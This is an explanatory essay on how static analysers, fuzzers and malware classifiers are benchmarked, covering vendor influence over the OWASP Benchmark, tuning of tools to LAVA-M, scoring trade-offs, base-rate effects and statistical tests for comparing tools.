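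|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 8% |
| 128 | 0% | 0% |
| 16,384 | 9% | 9% |
| About 2.1 million | 79% | 21% |
| About 268 million | 75% | 0% |

The fuzzer would look far better if many values triggered each bug in the suite, and useless if only one did.

LAVA-M, a suite that many later fuzzing papers used, contains 2,265 bugs in four small programs, and each bug has a single trigger value. A fuzzer found 16 of the bugs and symbolic execution found 27, but they had only two in common. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues took this small overlap as a sign that LAVA does not favour one strategy. It is some evidence of that, but 2,136 of the bugs are in one program, so a tool's total depends mostly on how well it works on that program.

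Delaitre and colleagues consider LAVA well suited to testing fuzzers because few inputs trigger its injected bugs. A fuzzer is unlikely to find one by accident, and a crash confirms each one it finds. Static analysers only point to a line of code, and the LAVA team could think of no way to count their false alarms without extensive manual work. A LAVA suite can therefore easily measure a static analyser's recall but not its precision.

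A vendor can also supply the injector. For the SATE VI exercise, NIST put 30 buffer errors into SQLite with a tool made by GrammaTech, which also entered its own static analyser, Code Sonar. According to a footnote in the report, this neither helped nor hindered Code Sonar, because the two products are completely independent. Separate code removes one source of bias, but a company could still build an injector that favours the kinds of bug its analyser handles well. Readers can't check whether Code Sonar benefited, because NIST anonymised the tools. One tool had a discrimination rate of 60% on SQLite, and the report doesn't indicate which company made it. The others that found anything had rates between 10% and 23%.

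### The OWASP Benchmark and its score

The best-documented dispute over a vendor's influence concerns the OWASP Benchmark, from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a charity that works to improve software security. OWASP describes it as a Java web application made up of small test cases, each containing either one deliberate vulnerability or code that only looks vulnerable. Version 1.1, released in May 2015, had 21,041 test cases. According to Contrast Security's *Accurately Assessing AppSec*, 11,835 of them were real vulnerabilities.

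Version 1.2 has 2,740 test cases and runs as a complete application, so it can test dynamic scanners and interactive tools as well as static analysers. Dynamic scanners attack the running application from outside, through its web pages. Interactive tools run inside the application and monitor how it handles each request.

The Benchmark's score is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

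score = TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN)

Here TN is the number of true negatives. A tool that flags 98% of the vulnerable cases and 5% of the safe ones scores 98 − 5 = 93. A tool that flags everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores about 50 − 50 = 0, so a tool gains nothing by raising alarms indiscriminately.

The overall score is an average across 11 categories of flaw. One category has 504 test cases and another has 35, yet each makes up one-eleventh of the score. A single case in the small category therefore counts about 14 times as much as one in the large one.

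Veracode (2015), a vendor of security-testing tools, objected that subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate hides a trade-off. In its example, a tool with a true-positive rate of 65% and a false-positive rate of 35% scores 30, the same as a tool with rates of 35% and 5%. In a program with 100 vulnerable places and 9,900 safe ones, the first tool would find 65 flaws and raise 3,465 false alarms, while the second would find 35 and raise 495. A company with a large security team might prefer the first tool, while a small company might prefer the second.

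The trade-off affects real products. Qwiet AI reported a score of 75 for its static analyser, which flagged every real vulnerability and a quarter of the safe cases. The company attributed the false alarms to a deliberate design choice. The Benchmark's scorecards list both rates, so the problem arises mainly when people quote only the difference between them.

### Who built it, and who advertised it

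Dave Wichers led the Benchmark project, with financial support from the US Department of Homeland Security. According to OWASP, he and Jeff Williams established the organisation that became the OWASP Foundation in 2004. By 2015 Williams was chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sells an interactive tool. OWASP welcomed Contrast as a premier corporate member in January of that year (OWASP, 2015).

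Contrast Security's September 2015 press release, *US Department of Homeland Security-funded project documents weak performance of application security* (2015), gave the company's product a score of 92%, against 33% for the best static analysers and 17% for the best commercial dynamic scanner. The day before, in *Why It's Insane To Trust Static Analysis*, Williams (2015) had accused static analyser vendors of overclaiming for more than a decade.

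OWASP's *Projects Handbook 2013* (2013) forbids projects to "unduly promote" a company and requires their leaders to disclose any sponsorship. After complaints from members, OWASP (2016) moved the Benchmark back to "Incubator" status until it had several supporters and was independent of vendors. The board said it was "not comfortable" with how the Benchmark had been used to promote a vendor's tool, but it called the project beneficial and worth developing and did not accuse anyone of rigging the test cases.

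Veracode objected most specifically to a script that comes with the Benchmark. An interactive tool can detect a flaw only when somebody uses the part of the application that contains it. The script exercises every input form, which ordinary testing rarely does, while dynamic scanners have to find the pages themselves. Veracode suggested multiplying an interactive tool's score by the share of the application that real tests reach, and used 65% as an illustration.

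That correction lowers Contrast's score from 92 to about 60, still well above 33, so the script can't explain the whole lead unless real coverage is far lower than 65%. Veracode was hardly a neutral critic, since it sold static and dynamic testing, but it also resold Contrast's product and disclosed that it did.

Other vendors disputed individual test cases, and the project's archived OWASP page records its replies.

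| Disputed point | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious scripts that arrive in a cookie | Fortify, Burp and Arachni considered this a real route of attack, but the suite labelled it safe | The project removed the test cases |
| A database query built unsafely, but only from fixed text | Some makers of static analysers wanted credit for reporting the weakness | The label stays "safe", but the scoring program can ignore warnings that a tool marks as not exploitable |
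| Flaws in code that can never run | Checkmarx reports them on purpose, because it believes developers should fix them | The project said the suite had no such code, "at least not intentionally" |
| One new cookie for each of hundreds of test cases | Burp's team found that servers began to reject requests | The project limited each cookie to its own test case |

The reply about code that never runs is unconvincing, because the same page's instructions for Checkmarx users state that the suite does "hide" flaws in such code and explain how to turn off the reports.

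The dispute over fixed text is harder to resolve. Nobody can attack a query built from fixed text, but a programmer might later replace that text with a user's input. OWASP labels a case "vulnerable" only if it is exploitable, and notes that the issue doesn't affect dynamic scanners, which report only what appears exploitable. The rule is clear and defensible, but static analysers lose points for reporting something that some of their customers want to know.

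### Which results become public

OWASP asks anyone who publishes a score to describe the tool's version and default installation, list every change to its configuration or rules, and give steps that others can easily repeat. These rules work only when people are allowed to publish their results, and OWASP warns that the licences of many commercial tools restrict publication. For this reason, it has released only an average for six commercial static analysers and a set of anonymous scorecards. A vendor can advertise a good score and use its licence to keep a bad one private, which makes the public scores of commercial tools look better than a complete set would.

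A vendor can also choose which part of a suite to emphasise. Contrast Security claimed to pass 73% of all cases in the US National Security Agency's test suite, but 99% of those representing flaws in web applications. Both figures could be correct. The 99% figure is the relevant one for a company that writes only web applications, but it would mislead one that writes other kinds of software.

### Default settings and expert operators

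Two people can run the same tool on the same suite and get very different scores. OWASP's policy is to compare tools largely as they come out of the box, while allowing "simple tweaks" that others can repeat. Its own advice shows how hard it is to draw that line:

- The scanner ZAP needs extra options switched on to test cookies and request headers, which many of the Benchmark's attacks use.
- ZAP runs faster with irrelevant checks switched off, but OWASP calls this "a bit like cheating", because nobody would do it on an ordinary website.
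- Only two of the five sets of Java rules that OWASP listed for the static analyser CodeQL include a rule for weak random numbers. With any of the others, CodeQL would probably score nothing in that category, which could cost it up to nine points overall.
- Kiuwan, another static analyser, includes a predefined configuration made for running the Benchmark.

Testing only default settings favours vendors who choose their defaults with benchmarks in mind, while allowing tuning favours tools whose operators know them well. In SATE VI, most toolmakers ran their own products, while NIST ran three of the open-source tools itself. A practical solution is to report two scores for each tool, one with default settings and one after a fixed number of hours of tuning by somebody who knows it. The gap between the two scores is useful to buyers, who may not have an expert.

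### When developers tune tools to a public suite

Once a suite is public, developers can adjust their tools to it. LAVA-M went from very hard to almost useless in about three years. In the 2016 experiment, the two tools together found 41 of its 2,265 bugs, or 1.8%. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) reports that techniques following a simple pattern found all the bugs in LAVA-M.

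This was possible because the bugs all have the same kind of trigger. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) explains that each bug compares one value from the input with one constant. A fuzzer can watch for such comparisons and copy the constant into the input, but this doesn't make it any better at finding flaws that depend on a sequence of events. The paper's own version of LAVA uses harder triggers, which combine three values from the input.

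A rising score doesn't prove such tuning, however. *Angora* (2018) presents a fuzzer that found far more LAVA-M bugs than its rivals did, including 103 that LAVA's makers could not trigger. The fuzzer also found 175 new bugs in eight established open-source programs, so its techniques worked outside the suite too. Testing a tool on material its developers have never seen is the best way to distinguish real progress from tuning. The same concern applies to language models, which may have seen a public suite in training.

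Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues expected public suites to go stale quickly and wanted test cases to be disposable. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) describes their plan for a service that would give developers fresh programs with unknown bugs and grade the results automatically. LAVA makes this practical because it can inject a bug into a 13,000-line program in about 15 seconds. But fresh bugs of the same form would not have solved LAVA-M's problem, because a tool tuned to that form can find new bugs as well as old ones.

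Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The developers of Fortify, Burp and Arachni could dispute the cookie labels because they could see how the Benchmark treated those cases. With a secret suite, tool developers have to trust the organiser, which is difficult if the organiser has ties to a competitor. Scores can also reveal what a secret suite contains. If developers can submit as often as they like, they can change one rule at a time and keep each change that raises the score.

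An organiser can reduce these drawbacks by limiting submissions, publishing a hash of the answer list before the test, and releasing the test cases afterwards. The hash lets everyone confirm that the organiser didn't change the answers after seeing the results. The organiser then needs new test cases for the next round, which take little work to produce with an injector but much more with real flaws.

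### Notice and comment in anti-malware testing

Companies that test anti-malware products have faced disputes over fairness for years, partly because a bad result can reduce a vendor's sales. In February 2017 CrowdStrike went to court to stop NSS Labs, a testing company, from publishing results for CrowdStrike's Falcon product. The court refused, and NSS published them. When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS withdrew the results and acknowledged that it had not properly configured Falcon with its preventive features switched on.

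The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers, adopted a standard for running such tests in 2018. It relies on three procedural safeguards:

- Notice: the tester announces the test in advance and tells the vendors whose products it will include.
- Disclosure: the tester publishes a plan that explains how the test will work, and discloses matters such as funding that could create a conflict of interest.
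- Comment: vendors can respond to the plan and dispute results.

A vendor that can check how the tester configured its product may catch a mistake like the one with Falcon before publication. But when AMTSO confirms that a test complied with the standard, it is confirming that the tester followed the procedure, not that the samples were representative or the results correct.

Giving vendors advance notice of a test also has a drawback, because they can prepare for it. A tester can limit this by announcing the method but keeping the malware samples secret.

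In 2018 NSS sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike and two other vendors under competition law, alleging that they had agreed to shut out testers who did not follow AMTSO's standard. Even if that claim was wrong, vendors have an interest in the rules for testing their own products, so a body that writes such rules needs enough independent testers and customers to outvote them.

OWASP has since adopted a general safeguard, its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), which covers everyone who takes part in OWASP's activities, including its board and staff.

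### No choice of test cases is neutral

Even a suite built by people with no commercial interest has to leave some flaws out, and any rule for choosing which to include will help some tools more than others. For example, including only flaws with a working exploit looks impartial and gives strong evidence that the labels are correct, but it favours tools that find exploitable flaws.

Suppose a set of programs contains 100 real flaws. Researchers have written exploits for 50 of them, and reviewers found the other 50 by reading the code. Tool A attacks running programs and tool B reads source code.

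| | Flaws with an exploit (50) | Flaws found by review (50) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 40 (80%) | 10 (20%) | 50% |
| Tool B | 25 (50%) | 35 (70%) | 60% |

A suite that requires exploits would rank A first by 30 percentage points, and a suite based on code review would rank B first by 50, even if every label in both suites were correct and every tool were run with equal care. Rigour and fairness conflict here because requiring stronger proof changes which flaws the suite includes.

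Declaring a suite's scope solves part of the problem. If the first suite's makers describe it as a test of finding flaws with known exploits, its result is accurate, and readers can see that the result may not apply to other flaws. DroidBench is likewise a reasonable suite for comparing taint analysers. But readers still can't tell how the tools would perform outside the declared scope, and people who quote a score often leave the scope out.

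Mixing sources also helps, because a tool can't win by suiting only one of them. But somebody then has to decide how much each source counts. If flaws with exploits make up a share w of the mixed suite, tool A wins when

80w + 20(1 − w) > 50w + 70(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 0.625. A suite with 60% exploited flaws would favour B, and one with 65% would favour A. Neither share is obviously right, so the results for each source should appear separately, with any overall score as an extra.

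Combining sources cannot cover a kind of flaw that all of them leave out. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues doubt that LAVA will ever be able to inject logic errors or cryptographic flaws, and EvilCoder covers only flaws in which unchecked data reaches a sensitive operation. A tool that specialised in finding broken cryptography would therefore get no credit for it in a suite that combined the two. The suite's makers should list the kinds of flaw they left out, so that buyers who care about those flaws know to look for other evidence.

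## How to compare tools on the same subjects and the same scale

Two tools can run on the same test cases and still get scores that mean different things. For example, one may count writing a phone's location to a log file as a leak, while the other ignores log files. Shared test cases are still necessary. The retrieval-based detectors in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* became comparable only when one team ran them on the same dataset. But evaluators also have to give every tool the same detection task, convert the results to one format, and choose a score that suits the software a buyer wants to check.

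### Asking six tools the same question

*Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?* (Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim, 2018) addresses the first two of these tasks for tools that look for data leaks in Android apps. Evaluations of such tools often compared the number of leaks a tool reported in each DroidBench app with the number in the app's description. A tool that missed the real leak and reported a false one would therefore get full marks. Some descriptions were also wrong. DroidBench lists one leak for the app StrongUpdate1, which has none, so a tool that correctly reported nothing would lose a point.

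Tools also describe the same leak differently. One DroidBench app sends the phone's identity number in a text message. FlowDroid reports the two calls involved and the method where the number is read, while DidFail reports only the two calls. A program can't match these reports until somebody converts them to a common form.

Pauck and colleagues built a framework called ReproDroid to do this. It has three parts:

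- A query language. A query can ask for every data flow in an app, or whether data flows from one particular call to another. Every answer gives the statement, method, class and app at each end of the flow.
- A program that runs the tools. It chooses a tool that can answer the query, runs it, and passes the output through a converter written for that tool.
- An assistant for preparing test cases. It lists the places where sensitive data might enter or leave an app. A person selects the ones that matter and marks each pair as a real leak or as a flow that doesn't exist. The assistant then runs the queries and scores the answers.

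Some answers differ in wording but mean the same thing. One tool may report that a leak starts where the app asks Android for its last known location, and another that it starts where the app reads the longitude from that location. ReproDroid lets the evaluator treat the two starting points as equivalent, and then accepts either answer.

The converters may introduce errors. DidFail's output doesn't always identify which of several similar calls it refers to, so its converter includes all of them. DidFail could therefore gain credit for a leak it didn't report, or lose marks for a false alarm it didn't raise.

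### Which published claims held

Pauck and colleagues used ReproDroid to run six taint analysers on 265 apps, 30 of them real and the rest small test apps. They first checked whether each tool supported the features its developers had claimed, such as following data through callbacks. Only five of these claims failed, although the team couldn't check DidFail's claims because that tool couldn't process the new test apps.

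Claims about accuracy held up much worse. The only one that fully held was FlowDroid's F1 score on a subset of DroidBench 2.0. Amandroid came close to its claim on another suite, ICC-Bench. On the versions of DroidBench before 3.0, FlowDroid scored 9% below its published figure, and the other tools with published figures scored 19% to 25% below theirs. DIALDroid's developers had reported an F1 of 91% for leaks that pass between apps, but ReproDroid measured 63%, which was still the best of the six tools.

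These gaps show that readers couldn't have compared the published figures with one another. The original papers may still have reported their numbers correctly, because the new evaluation used a different method. It checked which leak a tool had found, while earlier evaluations had often only counted leaks, and it mostly used the newest version of each tool with default settings.

The results on real apps are much weaker evidence. The 30 apps contained 841,514 possible pairs of starting and end points, too many to check. The six tools reported 1,007 of these pairs as leaks, and the team examined only the 26 that at least two tools had reported, confirming 22 and rejecting four.

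| Tool | Confirmed leaks reported (of 22) | Rejected leaks reported (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid | 22 | 0 |
| DidFail | 21 | 4 |
| IccTA | 6 | 0 |
| Amandroid | 1 | 0 |
| DIALDroid | 0 | 4 |
| DroidSafe | 0 | 0 |

Pauck and colleagues concluded that FlowDroid seemed the best choice for large apps. But labels based on agreement favour tools that work alike, and FlowDroid, DidFail and IccTA all use the Soot framework and the same method of identifying where data enters and leaves an app. Amandroid doesn't use Soot, and a real leak that only it found would not appear in the table. Nobody checked the other 981 reports, so the table can't be used to calculate any tool's recall. Pauck and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete.

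### Common formats and overlapping types of weakness

Static analysers for other kinds of software can use the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), which the standards body OASIS approved in 2020. A SARIF file lists each warning with the rule that triggered it, a message and a location in the code. It can also include the path that leads to the flaw. An evaluator can then read every tool's output with one program instead of writing a converter for each.

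SARIF standardises the layout of a report but not its meaning, so evaluators still have to handle tools that report the same flaw at different locations or under overlapping CWE types. Suppose a program multiplies two numbers to calculate how much memory it needs, and the result is too large for the variable that stores it. The program reserves too little memory and later writes past the end of it. A tool could correctly report an integer overflow, a heap-based buffer overflow or, more generally, an out-of-bounds write, and each has its own CWE number.

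The rule for matching a tool's reports to the answer list can decide the result of a comparison. Suppose two tools each find 40 of 50 buffer overflows. Tool A labels them with the specific CWE number used in the answer list, and tool B labels them with the number for out-of-bounds writes. Tool A has 80% recall and tool B has 0% if the numbers must match exactly, but both have 80% if the scoring program accepts either number.

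Groups can also be too broad. If every memory error counts as a match, a tool can get credit for reporting a different flaw nearby. In SATE VI, Delaitre and colleagues gave CWE numbers to the key steps of each bug's trace, including intermediate errors, so a tool could match the bug at any of those steps. This takes a lot of work. An easier check is to score the tools with both strict and loose matching. If the ranking changes, it depends on the matching rule and a buyer shouldn't rely on it.

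### Fourteen tools on 42 known flaws

Ranganath and Mitra compared a much wider range of Android tools. They began with 64 and dropped 41, for example because they were poorly documented, needed extra configuration or focused on malware. Another nine failed to run properly on a few trial apps, which left 14.

Each tool ran with its default settings on Ghera's vulnerable apps and, separately, on the secure versions. Each was tested only on the categories of flaw it was meant to cover, to be fair to specialised tools. Together, the tools found 30 of the 42 flaws, and no single tool found more than 15. The results for ten of the tools follow.

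| Tool | Flaws tested | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin-SA | 42 | 15 |
| MobSF | 42 | 15 |
| AndroBugs | 42 | 11 |
| QARK | 42 | 10 |
| AppCritique | 42 | 7 |
| JAADAS | 42 | 6 |
| DevKnox | 42 | 5 |
| HornDroid | 37 | 1 |
| DIALDroid | 33 | 0 |
| FlowDroid | 24 | 0 |

The order near the top is uncertain because the counts above don't match the recall figures in another of the paper's tables, which imply 13 flaws for MobSF and 14 for QARK.

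DevKnox detected five flaws but also flagged the secure versions of four of them, so its discrimination rate is only one in 42. Most of the other tools raised no false alarms about the flaws under test. But eight of the 14 tools also reported other vulnerabilities, and Ranganath and Mitra found that none of these existed. The precision figures exclude these reports, so they overstate how reliable a developer would find the tools.

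Simple tools, which search for suspicious patterns in the code, found all 30 of the detected flaws, while sophisticated tools, which analyse how data moves through an app, found only eight of them. Ranganath and Mitra suggest that the default settings may have hampered the sophisticated tools, which often need a list of the places where data enters and leaves an app.

This probably helps to explain why FlowDroid was among the best tools in ReproDroid but found nothing in Ghera. Pauck and colleagues made sure every tool recognised the relevant starting and end points in their small test apps, but Ranganath and Mitra did not supply lists of these points. ReproDroid also tested only data leaks, whereas Ghera covers flaws in cryptography, storage, web access and other areas. Ranganath and Mitra assigned tools to whole categories of flaw, so some of FlowDroid's 24 test cases may not have been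 data leaks.

ReproDroid's results are more useful to somebody who wants to track sensitive data and is willing to configure a tool, while Ghera's are more useful to a developer who wants to install a tool and find common flaws. Neither study shows that FlowDroid is good or bad in general.

Such results can change quickly after researchers contact a tool's developers. After an early round of tests, Ranganath and Mitra sent their findings to the developers of QARK, who released a new version two months later. The new version flagged ten of the vulnerable apps, up from three. Ranganath and Mitra then stopped contacting developers until the evaluation ended, because they wanted to test the tools as the public would find them.

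### How the share of flawed code changes a score

Ghera has one secure app for every vulnerable one, but in real software safe code is far more common than flawed code. This difference can reverse a ranking of tools even if each tool behaves exactly as it did on the benchmark.

Suppose tool X has 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 10%, meaning it flags 10% of safe places in the code. On a balanced suite with 500 flawed and 500 safe places, it makes 400 correct reports and 50 false ones, so its precision is 400/450, or 89%. In a program with 100 flawed places and 9,900 safe ones, X finds 80 of the flaws but also flags 990 safe places, so its precision is 80/1,070, or about 7.5%.

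In general, if a share π of the places are flawed, a tool with recall r and false-alarm rate f has

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

To reach even 50% precision when one place in 100 is flawed, X would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

Tool Y is more cautious, with 50% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The two tools swap places when flaws become rare.

| | Precision, half flawed | F1, half flawed | Precision, 1% flawed | F1, 1% flawed |
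|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 89% | 84% | 7.5% | 14% |
| Tool Y | 98% | 66% | 34% | 40% |

Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the share of flawed code (π), provided the flaws are equally hard to find. Buyers can put their own estimate of π into the formula if a suite publishes both rates, but not if it publishes only precision or F1. Ranganath and Mitra report informedness, which is the same measure as the OWASP Benchmark's score. It doesn't change with π either, but it hides the trade-off that Veracode objected to.

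### Malware classifiers tested in order of time

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this effect on two well-known Android malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They also tested a second problem, caused by changes in malware over time. Researchers usually mix apps from all years, train a classifier on a random part and test it on the rest. The classifier can then learn from malware that appeared after the apps it is tested on, which would be impossible in real use.

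The team collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the team chose 10%. The table gives F1 scores for training and test data with the same share of malware.

| Share of malware | Dates | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Mixed | 98% | 97% |
| 90% | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 94% | 96% |
| 10% | Mixed | 91% | 83% |
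| 10% | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 58% | 32% |

The first row resembles the test that produced MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 99%, in which 86% of the apps were malware. The classifiers look equally good in that row, but DREBIN leads by 26 percentage points in the realistic last row.

An F1 score means little when nearly every app is malware, as the second row shows. A program that called every app malicious would have 90% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 95%. DREBIN scored slightly less and MaMaDroid slightly more. If only 10% of the apps were malware, the same program would score 18%.

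Even the results in the last row may be slightly too favourable. The team called an app harmless if no antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged it, and malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they sampled from, which are probably harder to classify.

A classifier that gets worse over time has no single F1 score, which makes it hard to compare with others. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed AUT (area under time), which is roughly the average height of the curve of a score such as F1 plotted month by month.

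Later work supports the general finding but raises problems with the method. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) points out that with a single split between past and future, a classifier may happen to do well in the years chosen. It recommends repeating the test with a moving window of training and test periods. It also warns that the 10% estimate for malware may be out of date, and that researchers would need help from industry to get a better one.

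A tool's headline score can stay steady while its false-alarm rate rises. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), researchers trained a malware classifier on three months of data from the BODMAS dataset and tested it on each later month. Its ROC-AUC never fell below 0.9986, where 1 is perfect. ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious file a higher danger score than a random harmless one. But the researchers had set the alarm threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files, and in two months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. For a company that scans a million harmless files, the worse month would bring 6,200 false alarms instead of 1,000.

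The classifier also caught fewer of the malware families it had never seen, between 70% and 96%, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. These unseen families grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. This drop in detection is far smaller than the one in the Android experiment, so the size of the effect depends on the data and the classifier. Monthly retraining kept the false-alarm rate below 0.2% in every month but one.

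### When a lead is too small to count

Suppose tool A finds 15 of a suite's 42 flaws (36% recall) and tool B finds nine (21%). Whether A is clearly ahead depends on which flaws each tool found.

The flaws that both tools found, or that both missed, give no information about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the flaws that one tool found and the other missed. Say that A alone found nine and B alone found three. If the tools were equally good, each of these 12 flaws would be as likely to fall to A as to B, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to three, in either direction, is

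p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 4,096 ≈ 0.15

The numbers in brackets are the ways B could get zero, one, two or three of the 12 flaws, and 4,096 is the total number of ways to split the flaws between the two tools. Equally good tools would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time, so the lead is not significant at the usual 5% level. A ten-to-two split would be significant, with p of about 0.04.

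The same totals can lead to different conclusions. In every row below, A finds 15 flaws and B finds nine.

| Found by both | Found by A alone | Found by B alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 15 | 9 | 0.31 |

In the first row, A finds everything that B finds and more. In the last row, the tools find entirely different flaws, and a buyer would do best to run both. Readers can't see this difference if a paper publishes only totals. Ranganath and Mitra published each tool's output for each app, so readers can run the test themselves.

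A test that finds no significant difference between two tools doesn't show that they are equally good. With 42 flaws, it can easily miss a real but moderate difference. Comparing many tools makes the opposite mistake likely. Fourteen tools make 91 pairs, and if all the tools were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level could wrongly put one tool ahead in up to four or five pairs on average. Evaluators therefore need to apply a stricter threshold to each pair.

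The calculation also assumes the flaws are independent. Sixteen of Ghera's 42 flaws concern communication between app components, and a tool that analyses this communication may find several of them for the same reason. The p-value then overstates the evidence.

### Why there may be no single best tool

With enough test cases, a statistical test can establish that one tool is better than another on a particular suite, but not that it is better for every buyer. In Pauck and colleagues' results for six tools on DroidBench 3.0, a different tool won on each of four kinds of test case. These are the winners' F1 scores.

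| Kind of test case | Amandroid | FlowDroid | DroidSafe | DIALDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, pausing and closing parts of an app | 55% | 77% | 93% | 0% |
| Several tasks running at once | 67% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Communication within an app | 75% | 35% | 48% | 54% |
| Communication between apps | 43% | 0% | 17% | 63% |
| Average of all 18 kinds | 51% | 50% | 34% | 6% |

DIALDroid comes last on average because it ignores leaks that stay within one part of an app, so it scores zero on 16 of the 18 kinds. It would still be the right choice for someone mainly concerned with apps passing data to one another.

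Which tool does best can also depend on how severe the flaws are. *Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing* found that Yasca, a static analyser, was best at detecting high-severity flaws in web applications. The dynamic scanners Iron WASP and Vega did best on medium- and low-severity flaws.

Nunes and Medeiros built this variation into a benchmark for tools that analyse PHP, a common web language. Its four scenarios range from low-budget projects to high-end applications. They used it to compare five free static analysers on 134 WordPress plugins, and found that the best choice depended on both the scenario and the type of vulnerability.

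Scenarios also differ in how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra flaw found. In the program with 100 flaws and 9,900 safe places, tool X finds 30 more flaws than tool Y and raises 891 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra flaw. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each extra flaw takes about five hours of additional work. A bank might accept that, but the developer of a free game might not.

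### NIST's refusal to rank, and the buyer's case for a score

NIST has avoided rankings throughout its SATE exercises. The report on SATE VI warns that nobody should use the results for "rating or choosing tools". Delaitre and colleagues give several reasons:

- No single measure covers every aspect of a tool's performance.
- The choice and size of the test programs can greatly affect the results.
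- Analysts checked only the warnings related to known bugs, so they didn't assess the rest of each tool's output.
- In ordinary use, people write their own rules and suppress false alarms, which the exercise didn't reproduce.
- The toolmakers ran their tools in 2018 and 2019, and the report appeared in 2023.

They also keep recall and precision separate instead of combining them in an F1 score, because two very different tools can have the same F1. NIST wants the exercises to be collaborative because this encourages more toolmakers to take part. A vendor who expects to come last in a public ranking has good reason to stay away.

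The policy makes it hard for buyers to choose a tool, because few have the time or expertise to interpret dozens of tables. NIST advises them to test tools on their own code first. This is good advice for a large company, but a small one may not know which flaws its code contains and so can't measure recall. Several toolmakers told NIST informally that customers had demanded that they take part in SATE, which suggests that buyers already treat participation as a sign of quality, though it is a much poorer sign than a score.

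Other people can also make up a score when an organiser refuses to publish one. Vendors can then pick whichever figure suits them, as they did with the OWASP Benchmark. Fixing a formula before the test prevents vendors from choosing the most flattering one afterwards.

A reasonable compromise is to give each tool one score for each declared use, such as checking a banking system or a small website. The organiser would state in advance the assumed share of flawed code and how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional flaw found, and would publish recall and the false-alarm rate alongside the score. A buyer whose code or budget differs from the assumptions could then recalculate the score without repeating the evaluation. Tools whose scores do not differ significantly in a paired test would share a rank.

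## Why realism, known answers and large numbers pull against each other

The ideal test set for static analysers would be a collection of large commercial programs in which somebody had already located every flaw. No such collection exists, and in *Evaluating Bug Finders* Delaitre and colleagues estimate that building one would take immense resources. They list three characteristics that it would have:

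- Relevance: the code resembles the software that people run the tools on.
- Ground truth: the evaluator knows where the flaws are.
- Statistical significance: there are enough comparable flaws to tell a real difference between tools from luck.

Evaluators can easily get test cases with any two of these.

| Kind of test case | Relevance | Ground truth | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
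| Production software | Yes | No | Yes, if the program is large |
| Software with published CVEs | Yes | Yes, for the published flaws | No |
| Synthetic suites | No | Yes | Yes |

### What each kind lacks

NIST used all three kinds in SATE V, the exercise before SATE VI. *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, a later article by the same team, describes the work for C programs. The production software was Asterisk, a telephone exchange program with over 500,000 lines of code, and Wireshark, with over two million. Nobody knew all the flaws in either, so analysts checked a sample of 879 warnings by hand. These checks can estimate a tool's precision but not its recall. The labels "right" and "wrong" were too coarse, because some warnings were true but trivial, or pointed to poor code that posed no security risk.

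For the second kind, the toolmakers also ran their tools on later releases of both programs, in which developers had fixed published vulnerabilities. Locating each vulnerability in the code took so long that NIST ended up with only a few. It later collected 49 known flaws from one version of Wireshark, but even that number leaves a wide margin of error. A tool that finds nine of them has a recall of 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 31%.

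For Juliet, the synthetic suite, experts wrote short templates that each contain one flaw, and a program combined the templates with different kinds of surrounding code. The C version in SATE V had 61,387 flaws, and the eight tools together missed almost half of them.

This design allows experiments that real software doesn't, because the same flaw appears in many settings. The tools found about 20% of the flaws in the plainest test cases, about 16% when the suite added loops, branches or similar statements, and 9% when the dangerous data took a complicated route, for example through pointers or several functions. Toolmakers can use results like these to see what to improve.

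However, a tool that recognises a template will probably detect it in many of the settings where it appears, so 61,387 test cases provide much less evidence than 61,387 unrelated flaws would. A standard confidence interval would be far too narrow because it assumes that the cases are independent.

Synthetic code is also easier to analyse. In the Java part of SATE V, the tools were generally more precise on the synthetic suite than on two real programs, Openfire and JSPWiki. In the C part, recall was usually higher on Juliet than on the published vulnerabilities, but for one tool it was lower. A buyer therefore can't estimate a tool's performance on real code by subtracting a fixed amount from its Juliet score.

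### Which scores each kind can support

Delaitre and colleagues worked out which measures an evaluator can calculate from each kind of test case. Coverage is the share of weakness types in the test set that a tool can detect, and overlap is the share of flaws that more than one tool finds.

| Measure | Production software | Software with CVEs | Synthetic suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Limited | Limited | Applicable |
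| Recall | Not applicable | Limited | Applicable |
| Precision | Applicable | Not applicable | Applicable |
| Discrimination rate | Not applicable | Limited | Applicable |
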